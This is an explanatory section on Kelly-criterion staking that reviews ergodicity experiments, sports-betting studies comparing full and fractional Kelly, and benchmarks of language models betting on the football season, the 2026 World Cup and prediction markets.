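In the supplement to *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) dispute the theory behind the experiment. They object that the theory neglects individual preferences. This objection would hold even if the average person behaved as predicted, because people can adapt to compounding gains and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

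In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) reported a preregistered follow-up, meaning they published their planned analysis in advance. The researchers, who included Peters, updated participants' wealth after every choice. They again found strong evidence that people take different risks when gains compound than when they add up.

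These experiments are only indirectly relevant to the Kelly stake, because the participants chose between ready-made gambles and never decided how much to bet. Someone could prefer the gamble with the higher growth rate and still bet far more than the Kelly stake when choosing an amount.

### Benter's system

Bill Benter's betting system in Hong Kong dealt with both causes of loss. He combined his model's probabilities with the public's, which gave him more accurate estimates, and he reduced his stakes to allow for the remaining error and for the effect of his own bets on the odds.

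That effect can be large at a racetrack, where bets go into a shared pool that the winners divide after the track takes its share. Suppose a pool contains $100,000, of which $10,000 is on one horse, and the track keeps 20%. A winning bet on that horse pays $8 per dollar staked. If someone bets another $2,000 on it, the payout falls to $6.80. A bettor who calculates the Kelly stake from the $8 payout will bet too much.

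Benter's system shows how to apply the rule, but it isn't a controlled test. To measure the benefit of his cautious stakes, someone would have to place the same bets at full Kelly and compare the results.

### Different stakes on the same forecasts

In *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison using past races and matches. They applied several staking rules to the forecasts of each of their existing models, which covered three sports. They chose each rule's settings, such as the fraction of Kelly, on one part of the data and tested the rule on the rest. To see how much the results varied, they ran each test 1,000 times, shuffling the order of the events and leaving out a random 10% each time.

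The table gives final wealth as a multiple of starting wealth. Ruin means falling below 0.01% of starting wealth at any point.

| | Korean horse racing | US basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the dataset | 2,700 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Average margin | 20% | 3.8% | 3% |
| Forecasts compared with the odds | slightly better | worse | worse |
| Full Kelly: median wealth | 4.1 | 0.000009 | 0.000000002 |
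| Full Kelly: runs ending in ruin | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Fractional Kelly: median wealth | 3.4 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Fractional Kelly: runs ending in ruin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fractional Kelly: lowest wealth in any run | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

In horse racing, where the forecasts were better than the odds, full Kelly produced the highest median wealth, and staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount reduced it by about 18%. In the other two sports, the forecasts were worse than the odds, and full Kelly ruined the bettor in every run, as the earlier growth formula predicts.

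Fractional Kelly made money in all three sports, probably for the reason Hubáček and Šír give to explain how a poor forecaster can profit. Betting less in effect moved the bettor's beliefs towards the odds, which partly corrected them. Full Kelly therefore lost money because the forecasts were overconfident, even though the stakes were right for those forecasts.

A staking rule can also lose money when the forecasts are good. In horse racing, Uhrín and colleagues tested a rule that stakes a share of wealth equal to the gap between the model's probability and the bookmaker's, and it ruined the bettor in 85% of runs. The losses more likely came from backing the wrong horses than from staking too much. With a 20% margin, a horse can have a better chance than the public thinks and still be a bad bet. For a single contract, the rule's stake, p − m, is smaller than the Kelly stake, (p − m)/(1 −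 m).

Fractional Kelly avoided ruin, but few people would keep following it after losses as large as these. In the worst horse-racing run, the bettor was at one point down 99.7%, which doesn't count as ruin under this definition. The worst falls below starting wealth were 89% in basketball and 97% in football.

Two other versions of Kelly were safer. The first, proposed by Busseti and colleagues, limits the probability of a large loss. Its median results were almost the same as fractional Kelly's, and its worst falls were 99.1%, 86% and 91%. The second assumes that the forecasts are wrong in the most harmful way within a chosen range. Its median wealth was lower, at 3.0, 1.4 and 6.2 times the starting amount, but in its worst runs the bettor still had 8%, 23% and 28% of that amount.

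The size of the profits is less certain than the comparison between rules. All 1,000 runs reused the same events, so they can't show how the rules would do in a different period. The football bets used opening odds, which are easier to beat than the odds just before a match. The replay also assumes that bookmakers would keep accepting larger bets from a customer whose bankroll had grown tenfold.

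### Language models over a football season

In April 2026, the company General Reasoning published tests of five language models on *KellyBench*. Each model went through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, with the aim of growing its bankroll as fast as possible. It had past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write and run its own forecasting programs. After each day's matches, it received the results and could change its approach.

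| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, and 6 lost everything. The last column measures how good the models' forecasts were on the bets they placed. All five models' forecasts were worse than the market's, and the three models with the worst forecasts also lost the most money.

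For a full Kelly bettor at fair prices, the difference in log loss equals the average fall in log wealth per bet. GPT-5.4 placed about 115 bets per season, so with a difference of 0.016, full Kelly would have cost it roughly 84% of its bankroll, even without a bookmaker's margin. It lost far less because it generally staked a flat 4% to 8%, and in one run it mostly bet pennies.

Many runs also had problems with stakes. In seven, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it to place a bet. In nine, it had no principled way of choosing stakes when it bet. Some runs may belong to both groups. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly, but a formatting error led it to stake 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. One Gemini run calculated every stake from a fixed £200 instead of its current bankroll, so its bets didn't grow with its winnings.

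Calculating the stake correctly helped little when the belief was badly wrong. Before the first match of the season, a forecasting program written by Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. The Kelly stake for that belief is 0.276/0.875, or 31.5% of the bankroll, and Claude correctly bet a quarter of that, £17 of its £220. Burnley lost. Claude also lost two smaller bets on the match, which brought the day's loss to almost 13% of the bankroll.

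The bookmakers' margin of 5.3% made the test harder. If bookmakers spread this margin evenly across outcomes, each outcome costs 5.3% more than its fair price, and a bettor with no advantage loses on average about 5% of every pound staked. Someone who staked 5% of their current bankroll on each of 115 such bets would expect to lose about a quarter of their starting bankroll by the end of the season. The margin could explain losses as large as the averages for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but a sensible bettor would have placed fewer bets.

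*KellyBench* required at least one bet on each of the season's 120 matchdays, even if no bet looked worthwhile. Models could meet this rule with penny bets, and losing all 120 would have cost £1.20, or about 0.5% of the £220 starting bankroll. One GPT-5.4 run used penny bets on 60% of matchdays after finding that its forecasts were slightly worse than the odds. The rule therefore didn't force any model to place large bets without an advantage, and a model that did so had chosen the wrong stake.

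The benchmark also included two people, each of whom had a week to build a forecasting model. One had two years' experience of football modelling and made 5.1% from 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to sports betting, lost 4.3%. The first person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. All the results come from the same season, so five runs by one model are not five independent tests of its ability to beat bookmakers.

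### Trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six earlier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of this money. The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March, but one of them made no trades there.

These results don't show whether losses came from inaccurate probabilities or badly sized bets, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the models' probabilities were. They reported how often each model's positions paid off, but these win rates are hard to interpret without the prices. For example, GLM-4.7 won 31% of the positions it held until the event resolved and lost 16.0% overall, while a version of Grok 4.20 won 52% and lost 20.0%.

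No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly estimates a 90% chance of an event when the contract costs $0.60. The Kelly stake is 75% of the account, and the limit would cut it to a fifth of that. The smaller stake lowers expected profit if the model is right, but a gap of 30 percentage points between a model's estimate and the price is often a sign that the model is wrong.

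The limit gave less protection when several positions depended on similar events. The Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5% on 6 February, but on 11 February it lost 9% in a few hours when several related positions lost money together. Calculating the Kelly stake separately for each contract would not have prevented this, because the formula for a single bet does not include the other positions.

### Betting against the favourite at the World Cup

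In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four AI assistants on all 104 matches of the tournament, which ran from 11 June to 19 July. About a day before each match, the assistants searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money. They couldn't have learned the results in training because the matches hadn't happened yet.

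| Assistant | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes | Bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for all four assistants, but their own figures show a gain for Grok, on only five bets. They count a bet as against the market only if it backs an outcome other than the favourite. A Kelly bettor disagrees with the market whenever their belief differs from the price, and may back the favourite because they think its price is too low. Favourites happened to do better than their odds implied in this tournament, and staking $100 on the favourite in every match would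 have made $1,041.

The four assistants had very similar beliefs and picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. None had a lower squared error than the market, but on log loss, the measure that matters for Kelly growth, Grok scored 0.803 and Claude 0.806, against 0.807 for the market. Claude's forecasts were therefore about as good as the prices before the margin, yet it lost 18% of the money it staked. The loss may have been due to its choice of bets or to luck, since the standard error of the return on 73 equal bets at odds like these is roughly 15 percentage points.

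Ding and colleagues call Grok's staking "Kelly-like" because it bet more when it was more confident. But the Kelly stake depends on the gap between belief and price, and Grok's stakes correlated only weakly with that gap (0.13). Grok also bet on every match, even though its beliefs were usually close to the prices and the margin was about 5%.

The $100 limit also reset with each match, like the weekly dollar of Kelly's gambler who can't reinvest, so winnings didn't compound and no bettor could go broke. The World Cup results are therefore better evidence of how the assistants choose bets than of how well they would manage a bankroll.

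### The same forecasts with five trading rules

Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Forecasting*, July 2026) isolated the trading decisions by replaying forecasts that their AI system had already made on Polymarket. They applied five trading rules to the same forecasts and prices. Two of the rules used a filter that rejected trades for reasons such as low confidence, old market data or too much money already at risk on one event.

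| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every trade that looks favourable | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stake proportional to the gap | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 if the gap is over five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass the filter | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
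| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass the filter | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The first two rules made the same trades with the same total stake, so their results differed only because they divided the money differently. Staking more when the forecast was further from the price turned a modest loss into a severe one, because the forecasts furthest from the price tended to be the worst. In March 2026, for example, the system gave a NO contract on the oil price an 82% chance of paying out when it cost $0.346. A full Kelly bettor with that belief would stake 72.5% of their wealth.

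The last two rules also made the same trades as each other, and quarter Kelly did much better than fixed stakes. The Kelly formula itself may not explain the improvement, because a Kelly stake also rises with the gap, which was disastrous for the second rule. However, the formula puts more money on expensive contracts than a stake based on the gap alone, and the system limited the largest positions. The filter had also removed 16 trades, so the comparison between −55.5% and +15.9% combines better selection with different stakes.

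The forecasts were poor. Their average squared error was 0.329, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Even for the trades that passed the filter, the error was 0.258. A profit from such forecasts could be partly luck, especially with only 42 trades, some of which hadn't resolved and were valued at their current market price.

Wang and colleagues examined a larger set of 132 trades, which included trades by an earlier version of the system. A fixed $10 stake on each trade returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. They didn't compare Kelly stakes on this set because the earlier version had a bankroll about 100 times as large. The evidence for quarter Kelly therefore still comes from the original 42 trades.
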